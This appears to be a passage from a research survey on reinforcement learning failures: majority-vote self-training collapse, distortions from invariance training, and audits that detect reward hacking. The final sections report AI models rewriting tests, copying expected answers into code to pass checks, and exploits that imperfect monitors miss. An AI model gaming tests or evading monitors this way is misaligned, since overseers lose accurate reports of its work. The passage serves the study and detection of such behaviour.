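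Average accuracy does not show losses on individual problems. Lin and colleagues found that 0.7 percent of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6 percent were solvable at first but performance on them then got worse. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse on 53.8 percent of the problems in one set even as its average accuracy on that set rose.

### Lock-in and collapse

On problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won the vote early in training and then disappeared. Lin and colleagues tracked the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rose while several answers competed and fell once one had won. Accuracy dropped only after the flip rate had fallen, so the majority answer was most stable when it was lowering accuracy.

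Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that if two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few samples can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95 percent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the winning answer did not change for any of the 1,792 decided questions.

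Taking more samples solves only part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. In a small sample, the majority answer may differ by chance from the model's most common answer, which more samples would correct. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

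With enough training, a model can end up giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 competition problems. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Identical answers always agree, so they earn the maximum reward, much like the robot that always turns left. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

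He and colleagues tuned five methods that reward a model's agreement or confidence. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Small sets seem to change the model's behavior on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. Accuracy on other tests improved even when the majority answer was wrong for almost all of the 32 training problems.

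### Remedies for collapse

Several remedies use only the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority labels from the original model and kept them fixed, which prevented the collapse and worked about as well as the usual method at its best. Training on the third of problems with the clearest majorities delayed the collapse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a large enough bonus for varied answers prevented collapse. All runs collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at 1.18 times or more.

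TTRL-Guard, the method of Lin and colleagues, reduces the reward while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates after the model has settled on an answer to a contested question. For Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the share of problems on which performance got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. *CoRE* also gives weight to smaller groups of confident, related responses, but it raised accuracy only slightly more than plain majority rewards did, by an average of 21.7 percentage points compared with 20.4.

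These methods can slow or prevent a collapse, but they cannot independently detect when a confident majority is wrong. Other remedies use outside information. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels for 1 percent of the problems were enough to determine when to stop training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the model's attempts before counting the votes.

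### Training for invariance to small changes

Developers sometimes train reinforcement learning agents directly for local consistency by adding a penalty that grows when a small change to the observation could make another action look better than the chosen one. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that this training distorts the agent's estimates of its action values.

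The first part of the argument is a proof that exact values and invariance can conflict. Take two states at distance 1 from each other:

| | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.005 | 0 |
| Second state | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Suppose the estimates change linearly between the two states. The actions are then equally good 0.024 from the first state, and action 2 is better beyond that point. An agent with exact values therefore can't keep the same action everywhere within 0.05 of the first state. Korkmaz shows that an agent can do so if its estimates in the first state are 0.8 and 0.7. These estimates still rank the correct action first, but they overestimate its value by a factor of 160.

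The example proves that some distortion is necessary, but a smaller one would be enough, such as raising the estimate for action 1 from 0.005 to 0.011. Training may also reorder the other actions, because the penalty targets the second-best action and may push its estimate below that of a worse one. For instance, true values of 1, 0.50 and 0.48 could become estimates of 1.03, 0.485 and 0.494.

Korkmaz then tested trained agents on three Atari games. In a random share of states, the agent had to take the action it ranked second or the one it ranked last. If its estimates are accurate, taking the second choice should lower the score less than taking the last. The table shows the loss as a fraction of the possible drop in score, averaged over all shares of altered states.

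| Game | Standard: second choice | Standard: last choice | Invariance-trained: second choice | Invariance-trained: last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The standard agents ranked the two actions in the right order in all three games, though barely in Freeway, while the invariance-trained agents ranked them in the wrong order every time. The invariance-trained agents also assigned higher values to their best actions than the standard agents did, despite earning similar scores.

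The similar scores are the main reason not to reject such training outright. An agent normally takes only its first choice, so errors in ranking the other choices matter only when something depends on that ranking, such as when a safety system blocks the first choice and the agent has to use the second. These errors also make the margin a poor signal for when to abstain, because the training deliberately enlarges it.

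The gains in robustness can be large. Ahmed's best-protected robots succeeded far more often than ordinarily trained ones under attack, and almost as often when there was no attack. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) studied attacks that alter an agent's actions instead of its observations. Training against these attacks cut the attacker's successes almost by half but slightly reduced normal performance.

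This protection may not extend to other kinds of disturbance. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Korkmaz found that agents trained to resist attacks were more sensitive to low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across an image. A robot trained to ignore speckled camera noise might therefore react badly to a shadow across the corridor.

### Telling a stable exploit from stable competence

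After three rounds of training, the robot that scans and leaves without handing over its parcels is as consistent as one that always hands them over. To tell them apart, the engineer needs evidence from outside the policy and its reward.

The most direct evidence comes from measuring the outcome independently. The engineer could ask recipients whether their parcels arrived and would find that none had, even though the reward shows 100 percent success. Khalifa and colleagues similarly checked the arithmetic without using the result as a reward. In their task, even comparing the files before and after would have caught every hack, because the model had to edit a file to cheat.

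If measuring every outcome is impractical, the engineer can audit a random sample. The sample should include decisions with high consistency scores, since a stable exploit will also score high.

Reviewing only suspicious runs misses many cases of reward hacking. METR first searched for runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where this search had revealed hacking. The full reading found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed to raise the score. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which presents a set of long software tasks, used a language model to help examine all 1,300 runs. Vaid had language models review every submission that a detector had flagged and a random 10 percent of the rest.

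The engineer can also create situations in which the reward and the goal require different actions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a list of tasks with one description missing, and told them that the grader would check only whether each answer was present and in the right format. A competent model reports the missing description, while one that exploits the grader makes up an answer. The delivery robot could be tested by sending it to an office whose occupant is away. A competent robot waits and then brings the parcel back. If the robot instead scans the label and leaves as usual, its unchanged behavior is the warning sign, as it was with the moved coin in CoinRun.

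*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends also reporting whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. Closing one loophole may not be enough. After the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to rewrite tests, Khalifa and colleagues gave it ordinary programming problems. It cheated in 38 percent of its solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3 percent before training. It now cheated by copying expected answers into its code, which a check for edited test files would have missed.

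Penalizing the exploits that a check finds can reduce reward hacking, at least when the check catches all of them. Khalifa and colleagues used a detector that caught every hack, and their penalties brought hacking below 20 percent while the model continued to get better at arithmetic. METR warns that penalties based on an imperfect monitor also favor exploits that the monitor can't see. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing them.
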